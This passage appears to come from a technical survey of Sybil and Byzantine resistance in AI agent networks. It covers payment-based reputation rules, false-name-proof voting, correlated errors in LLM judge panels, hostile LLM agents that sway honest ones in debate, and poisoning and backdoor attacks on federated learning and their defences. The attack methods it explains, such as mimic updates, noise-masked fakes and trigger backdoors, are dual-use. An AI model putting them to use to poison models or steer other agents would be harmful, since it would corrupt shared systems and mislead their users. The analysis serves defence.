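Collaborative filtering, a standard method in online shops, counts how many customers of the buyer's existing providers also use a new provider. It predicts choices about as well as Anduin, but an attacker can take first place at a cost of 0.9% of the buyers' spending, compared with 20% under the amplified rule, so Anduin's advantage is its resistance to manipulation. Weighting payments differently raises the amplified rule's accuracy to 23.6%. The paper presents this figure alongside the 20% attack cost, although the two come from different versions of the rule. Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which issues USDC and has an interest in showing that payment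 records are useful as reputation. Anyone can check the proofs, but other researchers should repeat the measurements.

The 20% is also an average over buyers who spent very different amounts. The largest had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place in its ranking for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The attack is profitable if this buyer then spends more than $291 on the attacker's worthless services. The attacker may also recover some of its costs by using or reselling what it bought from the honest providers.

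Anduin's rules weigh money, so a retailer's 200 purchasing agents don't gain influence simply by being numerous. The rules do give large spenders more influence, as weighting votes by stake would.

### Where the first trust comes from

A rule computed from one member's viewpoint needs a starting point. AgentValve starts from "TrustRoots", a set of agents assumed to be honest. These agents extend the first trust and act as a small central authority, but AgentValve does not specify who chooses them. A dishonest root could extend unlimited trust to its own fakes, which would remove the $20 limit in the example.

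Anduin starts from each buyer's own purchases, which needs no authority but leaves new buyers without any ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved providers, which someone has to maintain. The rules also assume that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by selling the buyer something cheap and genuine. Suppose a buyer has paid one cent for a forecast from a service that the attacker owns. A thousand fake identities can each send a cent to that service and another to the attacker's new provider, and the attacker gets all the money back. Two of Anduin's three rules then give the new provider $10 of credit. The maximum-flow rule, which is the least accurate of the three, gives it only one cent, because that is all the buyer has spent at the attacker's first service.

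Newcomers who want to sell do little better than in Friedman and Resnick's model. Under AgentValve, a new provider can buy its first trust from a root for a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so it must pay $100 to accept $100 of orders at once. The fee prevents an attacker from making an immediate profit on one detected fraud, but an honest provider has to earn it back. Under Anduin, a new provider has no rating until someone with shared suppliers buys from it, and the tests left out providers with only one buyer.

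### Is a payment evidence of good work?

An x402 buyer normally pays before seeing the result, so a first payment shows only that the offer looked attractive. In Anduin's data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had just one payment between them. Many payments don't come from independent customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. It classed 21.2% as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Such a group may be a platform moving its customers' money rather than a fraudster, but its payments still aren't independent recommendations.

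At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was independent spending, and Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. The catalogue's 25,163 entries for Base led to just 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

Closed loops among strangers don't affect Anduin's ratings, because they never involve a buyer's existing providers, but they may affect its test results. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but describe no filter for linked wallets. If an operator's wallets all paid one of its services and then moved on to the next, Anduin would easily predict the move, even though it had nothing to do with quality. The 813 test buyers were also a tiny minority, because only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers made any payment in the following 30 days.

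Sponsored fees are another weakness. Ling and colleagues estimate that repeating all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and that facilitators would pay them. Anduin's attack costs are based on the attacker paying 1.7 cents per transaction. Such fees make up almost all of the $217,539 needed to top a ranking by number of buyers, so the true cost could be close to zero. The version of Anduin in the table also counts the fee as part of each payment, so an attacker who sends a known provider a hundredth of a cent gets credit for about 1.7 cents. If a facilitator pays the fee, that credit is almost free. Counting only the money that reaches the provider avoids this and lowers the amplified rule's accuracy only slightly, to 22.5%.

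Repeat business is better evidence, because a customer who comes back has seen the earlier results. When Ramji and colleagues weighted each link by the number of days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified rule ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. An attacker can forge this record too, but has to wait a day for each additional point, and the researchers could not put a dollar value on that delay.

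## When does agreement among many agents count as evidence?

An agent with no reliable ratings can ask several other agents its question and take the most common answer. That answer can mislead it if one party cast many of the votes, or if agents from separate parties all made the same mistake.

### Voting when anyone can vote twice

In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by using more than one identity. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because anyone on the losing side can register enough extra identities to win.

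*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) considers voting rules that treat the options alike, never make a voter regret voting and give nobody a reason to vote twice. With two options, hardly any rule meets these conditions. The best one chooses an option if every vote favours it and otherwise tosses a coin. Every other one is a mixture of this rule and a plain coin toss. To see why, call the options A and B, and let P(*a*, *b*) be the probability that A wins with *a* votes against *b*.

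1. Someone who has voted for A must not gain by voting for A again. Once A has one vote, further votes for A therefore cannot raise P.
2. Voting for A must never hurt A, so further votes cannot lower P either.
3. The same holds for B, so P(*a*, *b*) equals P(1, 1) whenever both options have at least one vote.
4. The rule treats the options alike, so P(1, 1) is 1/2.

With 100 votes for A and one for B, the rule decides by coin toss. A single hostile agent can turn any unanimous decision into a coin toss, and in a network of thousands somebody will nearly always disagree anyway. With more than two options, the rule picks two at random, regardless of the votes, and then applies the same procedure to that pair.

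The theorem assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each voter one free vote and charge for the rest. Let *c* be the price of an extra vote as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have votes and A is ahead, the best false-name-proof rule lets A win with probability

min(1, 1/2 + *c*(*a* − *b*)).

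Each extra vote for A then raises its chance of winning by at most *c*, which is no more than the vote costs. With *c* = 0.15, a 5 to 3 result in A's favour gives it an 80% chance of winning. Near-ties are rare in a large electorate, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

The electorate may have to be very large, though, before the majority is certain to win. If an extra identity costs $1 and winning is worth $20,000 to an attacker, *c* is 0.00005. If 10,000 honest agents then split 6,000 to 4,000, the majority would win only 60% of the time. It would need a lead of 10,000 votes to be certain of winning. Voters who want the same outcome can also share the cost of fakes. Wagman and Conitzer's best rule against such coalitions does much worse. With *c* = 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of voters preferring A, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in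 very large electorates.

Another option is to check some identities. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes testing whether selected groups of votes came from different voters, and discarding some of those votes if they didn't. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) accept that some fake identities will vote. They look for voting rules that will probably still give the right result, and for a statistical test of how far to trust that result.

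### Quadratic voting and auctions

Quadratic voting charges *V*² credits for *V* votes, which is meant to let people show how strongly they care about an issue without letting the rich dominate. But one identity pays 10,000 credits for 100 votes, while someone with a hundred identities could buy one vote with each for a total of 100 credits.

*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fees for creating and using extra wallets don't stop attackers from gaining votes by splitting their tokens, although supporters of quadratic voting have argued that they would. If each wallet costs a fee *f* and a wallet holding *w* dollars' worth of tokens gets √*w* votes, an attacker with a budget of *A* can afford *A*/(*w* + *f*) wallets, which together have *A*√*w*/(*w* + *f*) votes. This total is largest when *w* = *f*, so the attacker spends half its budget on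 fees and gets *A*/(2√*f*) votes. With a fee of $1, a budget of $10,000 buys 5,000 votes, compared with about 100 from a single wallet. Doubling the budget doubles the votes, just as it does under one vote per token. A higher fee lowers the number of votes per dollar but leaves votes proportional to the budget. Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for every rule under which votes grow more slowly than holdings.

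They also recalculated fifty real votes at five blockchain organisations whose token holders decide on spending and rules. If Uniswap, one of the five, had used quadratic voting, an attacker could have captured a vote worth $300 million with about $75,000 split across many wallets. The same money in one wallet would have given the attacker only 1/259 of the votes needed. The calculation assumes that everyone else keeps their tokens in the same wallets. If all holders split theirs, the attacker would lose most of this advantage, but quadratic voting would then be little different from one vote per token.

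Researchers first studied false names in auctions, where participants bid instead of voting. Suppose a dataset and an hour of computing time are for sale. Agent X would pay up to $100 for both and agent Y up to $80, and neither has any use for just one of them. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, the seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A bidder with one identity therefore has no reason to lie about what it would pay, so Y bids $80 and loses.

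But Y can register two identities and bid $80 for the dataset under one and $80 for the computing time under the other. Together they beat X. Each identity pays $20, the lowest bid with which it would still have won, so Y gets both goods for $40 although X valued them more. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proves that no auction of several goods can be false-name-proof and always allocate the goods efficiently. The standard auction is safe if each additional good is worth less to bidders the more they already have. For agents that need data, computing time and tools to do a job, the opposite will often be true, because one part is useless without the others.

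### Honest agents that make the same mistakes

Suppose every identity belongs to a different principal and votes honestly. If 100 agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. But agents that run on the same or similar models don't make independent errors.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* errors has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

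*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *n* = 100 and *r* = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. A thousand agents would also count as about 3.3, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time.

The approximation is good when all agents are about equally accurate, all pairs are about equally correlated and all votes have equal weight. It can fail badly when the agents form blocs. If 50 of 100 agents always give identical answers and the other 50 are independent, the average correlation is about 0.25 and the formula gives the equivalent of 3.9 independent votes. Someone who knew about the bloc could count it once and have 51. The formula also measures only how much the result varies, not whether it is biased. If the agents share a model that is biased towards the wrong answer, a larger panel will choose that answer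 more reliably.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using better models in a panel may therefore make its members more accurate but less independent. Shared errors also affect agents that grade other agents' work, because a grader accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

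Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gave 2.16. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

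*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same weakness in a panel of 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so a majority vote did worse than the best model alone.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model | Kohli's prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
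| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% | – |

The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows which model is best until someone has checked the answers. The first three tasks also define the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "shared errors" may be defensible readings. But on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 votes. On the full sets of questions for these three tasks, ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models, so hard questions explain only part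 of the correlation.

Obvious remedies did little. Using only one model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when the right answers were used to set the weights.

Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models still counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by this measure. In panels of five or seven models, it helped somewhat to replace one or two strong but redundant members with individually weaker ones. This made the panels 25 to 56% more diverse by a related measure and up to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

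### Groups with hostile members

The classical theory guarantees agreement as long as fewer than a third of the members are hostile. Groups of language models can fail to agree even with no hostile members. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to settle on one of the whole numbers they had been given at the start. The agents had no stake in which number was chosen. Of 600 runs, 41.6% ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 67.4% for agents running on the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for those on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

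An ordinary program could have solved this version of the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The models had the rules and a goal, but no such procedure. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the classical theory, which assumes that honest members follow a fixed protocol exactly.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement, although it takes four to make up a third of the group. Most failed runs ended in deadlock, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. The hostile agents had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't give different orders to different lieutenants as the treacherous commander does.

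A fixed rule for processing messages can help agents agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), 15 honest agents running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B also failed to reach agreement, even when there were fewer hostile agents than the theory allows. When the honest agents applied a classical filter that discards extreme values, they agreed in nearly every run. The test favoured the filter, because the hostile agents pushed towards the extremes and had no information about it. It is also unclear what would count as an extreme value when agents exchange arguments instead of numbers.

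Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested groups that answered questions in words. Each group had four strong honest agents running on GPT-5, two weaker honest agents, and one hostile agent that gave wrong answers and always reported complete confidence. In an existing method, agents give more weight to answers reported with high confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, this method cut the strong agents' accuracy from 85% to 17% and the weaker agents' from 72% to 17%.

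Under Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that score below its own, and then revises its answer. The strong agents' accuracy went from 83% to 82%, and the weaker agents' from 77% to 80%. These differences mean little with only 30 questions, but the collapse under self-reported confidence is too large to be chance.

The shape of the network mattered mainly for confidence weighting, the weaker method. Its average accuracy across all seven agents fell to 14% in the fully connected network, 21% in a random one and 37% in a third layout. When receivers scored the answers, accuracy stayed between 66 and 70% in all three. Lee and colleagues also give a condition for networks in which each agent may discard up to *F* neighbours. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with at least *F* + 1 neighbours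 outside that group. Otherwise, discarding could split the network into parts that settle on different answers.

### Why persuasion can defeat a correct count

Lee and colleagues guarantee that, if no agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent's own language model assigns the scores, so a false argument that the model rates as sound gets a high score and passes the filter.

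The classical theory doesn't account for hostile agents persuading honest ones, because it assumes that reading a message never makes an honest member less honest. Suppose that 70 of 100 honest agents reach the right answer to a question, and ten hostile agents join the vote. An immediate count gives 70 votes to 40 for the right answer. If the agents debate first and the hostile ones persuade 20 of the 70 to switch, the count is 60 to 50 for the wrong answer, even though only 9% of the members are hostile and the protocol has counted every vote correctly. In Cui and Du's experiment, a confident minority won over the other agents in a debate in this way.

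Even a perfect Byzantine protocol would not have helped. It guarantees that honest members reach the same decision, and that if they all start with the same answer, they keep it. If they start with different answers, it doesn't guarantee that they will choose the correct one.

Agents can limit persuasion by fixing their answers before they see anyone else's, but then they may miss a chance to learn from each other. In Lee and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, with every agent connected to every other, confidence weighting lowered the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50% but raised the weaker agents' from 23% to 49%. A group could count its answers before and after a debate and compare the two. A large shift towards the initial minority's answer would be a reason to check the arguments before acting on the result.

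ERC-8033, one of the proposed Ethereum standards that Xia and colleagues reviewed, uses sealed answers for a council of agents that supplies information to other programs. Each member puts up a stake and publishes a commitment that hides its answer but prevents it from changing the answer later. All members then reveal their answers. Sealing stops members from copying or persuading one another during the vote, but one party can still fill several seats if it can afford the stakes. Agents with different owners may also seal the same wrong answer if they run on similar models. At the correlation Kohli measured, a council of 100 would count as about 2.5 independent votes.

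## How well can a jointly trained model withstand poisoned updates?

Agents can also pool what they learn by training a model together, usually through federated learning, in which they share updates to the model but not their data. A poisoned update can do more harm than a false vote because it may affect every answer the model gives afterwards.

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. In one step of training, a server sends the current parameters θ to all *n* members. Each member runs the model on its own data and calculates a gradient, a list of the same length that shows how the model's error would change if each parameter rose slightly. The server combines the gradients, usually by averaging them, and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

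θ_new = θ − γ(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*,

where γ sets the size of the step. The server then sends out the new parameters, and the next step begins. In many systems, members train for several steps by themselves before reporting back. In decentralised learning there is no server, and each member combines its own model with those of its neighbours.

A single attacker who knows the other updates can set a plain average to any value, just as one rating can move an agent's average on ERC-8004. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that giving each member a fixed weight doesn't help, because the attacker can adjust its update to account for the weights. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates can't hit a target exactly, but can still dominate the average by sending a large enough update.

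### Rules that limit extreme updates

Several rules can replace the average. In the list below, *f* is the number of Byzantine members a rule has to tolerate.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter's proposed values separately.
- The trimmed mean discards the *f* largest and *f* smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one member's whole update. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest others, and it picks the update with the lowest total.
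- MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.
- Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, starts from the previous step's result. It pulls in any update that is further away than a set radius, then averages them all.

Suppose the model has one parameter, and five honest members send 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. The target result is their average, 5. Two attackers also take part, so *n* is 7 and *f* is 2. MultiKrum averages five updates here, and clipping starts from 4 with a radius of 3.

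| Rule | Both attackers send 100 | Both attackers send 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 32.1 | 4.1 |
| Median | 6 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.7 | 3 |
| Krum | 4 | 2 |
| MultiKrum | 5 | 2.6 |
| Centred clipping | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Krum scores each update by its distance to only its nearest neighbours because a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, fails against two colluding attackers. In an example with seven updates, one attacker sends 1,000 and the other sends 170.8, which is the average of all seven. The simpler rule picks 170.8 because the average always has the smallest total squared distance.

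All the robust rules do well in the first column, where the attackers send an absurd value. In the second column, the attackers copy the honest member that sent 2, and every robust rule does worse than the plain average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) call this a mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. No filter can recognise the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update.

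A minority of attackers can reverse the direction of training. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest members send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so training on the median moves the parameter the wrong way.

### When an honest member looks like an attacker

No rule for combining updates can give a useful guarantee once half of the members are Byzantine. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work for this limit. If 50 members send 0 and 50 send 1,000, either group could be the honest one, and any value the server chooses will be at least 500 away from one of the two possible right answers.

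Below one half, much depends on how similar the honest members' data are. If all members draw their examples from the same source, their gradients differ only by chance, and more data brings them closer together. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the error of the trimmed mean is then of the order

α/√*k* + 1/√(*kn*),

where α is the share of attackers and *k* is the number of examples each member holds. With a hundred times as many examples per member, the error falls to about a tenth.

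Members of an open network rarely have such similar data. Suppose eight of ten members send 0 and two send 1, and the server knows that two of the ten are Byzantine. If the two that sent 1 are the attackers, all the honest members agree on 0, so a sensible rule must return 0. But if the attackers are among the eight, the honest members sent six zeros and two ones, which average 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 in the second case too and is wrong by 0.25. It then ignores the two unusual members, who may have held data that the others lacked.

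Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its robustness coefficient κ*. This is the largest possible ratio between the squared error of the rule's result and the variance of the honest updates. In the example the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so the ratio is 1/3. In general, no rule can have a coefficient below

*f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

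With 100 members, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 attackers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although engineers had long preferred it to Krum. For 10 attackers, their formulas give a coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, both well above the minimum of 0.125.

These figures apply to a single step. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated what differences in data do to the finished model. Let *g* be the average of the honest members' gradients. They assume that the average squared distance between an honest member's gradient and *g* is at most

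*G*² + *B*²‖*g*‖²,

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*. At the model that suits the honest members best as a group, *g* is zero, so *G* measures how much they still disagree there. One retailer's agents might want to raise a parameter that another's want to lower, for instance. *B* measures how fast the disagreement can grow as the model gets further from that point.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the share of attackers satisfies

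*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²).

Even below that share, an attack can leave the honest members' average loss above its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) · *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) · *G*².

Here μ describes how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. The result covers losses with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, and a similar result applies to neural networks, whose loss can have many low points. More training cannot remove the error, because it comes from not knowing which participants are honest.

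The tolerable share of attackers is one half when *B* is zero and one quarter when *B*² is 2. Allouah and colleagues observed a similar limit in a test where ten honest members, each holding images of only one digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The attackers sent their gradients with the sign reversed. Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the members, which meant four or more attackers.

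### What differences in data cost in practice

The robust rules can do harm even without attackers. If three honest members send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the model learns nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same weakness in their bucketing study, in which 20 honest members trained on digits, some much rarer than others. When the data was split unevenly among the members, the plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Krum and the median had learned the common digits but not the rare ones.

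In another test, five of the 25 members used the mimic attack. When the honest members had different data, accuracy was 92.7% under the plain average, 64.3% under the median and 37.3% under Krum. Centred clipping did much better than the other robust rules, at 91.5%. When all members had similar data, no rule fell below 90%.

Bucketing, the remedy in Karimireddy and colleagues' paper, randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging makes the honest inputs to the rule more alike. But one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so groups of two can double the share of bad inputs. Under the mimic attack, groups of two raised Krum's accuracy from 37% to 53% and the median's from 64% to 79%.

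*Fixing by Mixing* replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying a rule. If the attackers in the table send 100, mixing turns the seven updates into five 5s and two 44s, and the median is exactly 5. If they send 2, the median becomes 2.6, slightly worse than without mixing. The method's worst-case guarantee matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor, but mixing doesn't improve every result.

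Using a larger model can partly solve this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a model with enough parameters may fit every honest member's data at once. In that case *G* is zero, and the honest members' updates agree more and more as training goes on, which makes an attacker's updates easier to spot. They prove that training can then reach the best model despite some attackers. But *B* may still be large, and the larger it is, the smaller the share of attackers that training can tolerate.

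### Small pushes over many steps

An attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction at every step while staying within the normal variation among honest updates. No single push looks suspicious, but together they can move the model a long way. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in *Learning from History* that this attack defeats every aggregation rule that treats each step separately, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

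Their remedy is for members to send a running average of their gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

*m*_new = (1 − β)*g* + β*m*_old.

Suppose honest gradients vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker always pushes by 0.5. In a single step, that variation hides the push. With β = 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last hundred steps, which reduces the honest variation to about 0.07. The push is still 0.5, about seven times as large, so a robust rule can limit it. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on an image-recognition task with 25 members, five of them attackers in most runs. Clipping combined with momentum did best in almost every test. Its mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results, because it holds only up to 10% attackers and the error bound contains a factor of 4,000.

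Momentum also works only if the same members stay Byzantine throughout. If different members can be Byzantine at each step, the proof applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues note that attackers might pose as other members or as several at once, and suggest preventing this by registering all participants in advance. Without registration, an attacker can return under new keys at every step, and its new identities will have no history by which to detect them.

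### What free identities do to the guarantees

Each of these guarantees assumes a limit on the attacker's share of members. If identities are free, an attacker can void them all by adding as many fake members as there are honest ones, as it can with a median of price quotes.

An attacker needs fewer fake members when the honest members' data differ. With *h* honest members and *f* fakes, *n* is *h* + *f*, so Allouah and colleagues' condition becomes *f* < *h*/(1 + *B*²). The table shows this limit for 1,000 honest members. The last column gives the unavoidable error as a multiple of *G*²/8μ.

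| *B*² | Tolerable share | Fakes that void any guarantee | Minimum error with 200 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 500 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 334 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 112 | Unlimited |

Weighting updates by stake would remove the advantage of creating fake identities, but an agent with rare data and little stake would have almost no influence on the model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that poisoning attackers could realistically control at most about one in a thousand clients of a large commercial system. They found that at such shares, simple defences with little overhead were enough to protect the model's overall accuracy. This is good evidence for a company that trains on the phones of its own app's users, where an attacker who wants 0.1% of ten million clients has to take over 10,000 phones or get 10,000 fake ones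 past the company's checks. The finding depends on this control over entry, so we can infer little from it about open agent networks, where the same attacker can generate 10,000 keys on a laptop.

Attacks that use fake clients need no real phones. In one that Cao and Gong proposed in 2022, the fakes hold no data. The attacker chooses a bad model in advance, and the fakes send exaggerated updates that point from the current model towards it. According to a survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), model poisoning through fake clients can greatly reduce accuracy even when the classical defences are in place. Fakes that imitate ordinary training are also becoming easier to make. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises earlier Sybil attacks for depending on shared client data, and uses artificial data instead.

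The survey mentions that some systems limit how many new clients can join per round. This slows an attacker but doesn't keep it out. If a network admits ten new clients per round and only one honest client wants to join each round, the attacker can fill the other nine places with fakes. In a network that starts with 1,000 honest clients, the fakes would outnumber the honest clients after 126 rounds.

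### Looking for updates that are too similar

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that an attacker may need only one or two fake clients to poison a model. Ten honest clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each held all the images of one digit. The fake clients held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one fake, the model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two it misclassified 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%, so a user might not notice the attack. The setting favoured the attacker, because only one honest client had any 1s and two fakes could outweigh its updates. But a network whose members have specialised data may be in the same position.

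Their defence, FoolsGold, sets no limit on the attacker's share. It assumes that fakes working towards one goal will send more similar updates than honest members with different data:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all steps so far.
2. It compares the directions of these totals for every pair of clients. The cosine similarity is 1 if two totals point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
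3. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. A correction protects honest clients that happen to resemble a fake.
4. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes low weights towards 0 and high ones towards 1.

For example, two fakes with a similarity of 0.95 each get a weight of 0.05, while an honest client whose highest similarity is 0.2 gets 0.8. If 0.8 is the largest weight, rescaling raises these weights to about 0.06 and 1, and the final adjustment cuts the fakes' weights to 0.

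FoolsGold withstood an attack by 990 fake clients against ten honest ones. None of the guarantees discussed so far holds when fake clients make up that large a share. In another test, with five fake clients, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of the attacked images, whether or not the honest clients' data overlapped.

FoolsGold looks for participants whose updates resemble each other, so it did worst against a single attacker. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with MultiKrum, set to tolerate one attacker. Together, the two defenses stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fake participants attacking at the same time. Neither defense could stop both attacks alone.

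Attackers who know the method can disguise themselves. One fake can add random noise to its update while another subtracts the same noise, so the two updates look different but their sum is unchanged. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's answers. They also describe a subtler attack, in which each fake sends poison only when its record isn't too similar to the others'. At the strictest setting they report, the attacker needed at least ten fakes for every honest client that held the relevant data, compared with two in the undefended system, though the extra fakes add little expense if identities are free.

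FoolsGold also requires the server to see each client's update, which rules out secure aggregation, a technique that protects privacy by revealing only the total. If attackers can see individual updates too, they may be able to turn the defence against an honest client by copying its updates exactly. The two records would then match, and FoolsGold would cut both clients' weights to zero. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see other clients' updates.

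That assumption fails in decentralised learning, where neighbours receive each other's models. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts FoolsGold to this setting. A member that compares only its own neighbours' models will miss a fake neighbour if the other fakes are connected elsewhere in the network. In the paper's system, SybilWall, members therefore pass on signed summaries of the models they have received from others. A member can then discover that a neighbour's model closely resembles one from a distant part of the network.

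In simulations with 99 honest members, only SybilWall was consistently among the best methods tested. Attackers did better with fewer fake identities, because larger groups were easier to detect. SybilWall therefore removes much of the benefit of a Sybil attack, but it cannot stop an attacker that uses a single identity.

It also assumes that every member has at least one honest neighbour and that the attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each fake. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that a click farm would break the second assumption. Rented computing power would also break it, and separately trained fakes would resemble each other less.

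### Why limits on shares miss backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small square in the corner of an image. The guarantees based on shares limit how much an attack can raise the model's loss on honest members' data. That data doesn't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can have almost the same loss on it as a clean one.

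Honest training does little to remove a backdoor, because honest members have no examples that teach the model to ignore the secret trigger. By contrast, if fake identities teach a model to read 1s as 7s, honest members' correctly labelled 1s counteract this. In Werthenbach and Pouwelse's tests, the success of backdoor attacks kept rising throughout a long run, even with SybilWall. They suggest stopping training once the model's accuracy levels off, which doesn't help a network that needs to keep learning. Combining SybilWall with a median lowered the attack's success but also the model's accuracy.

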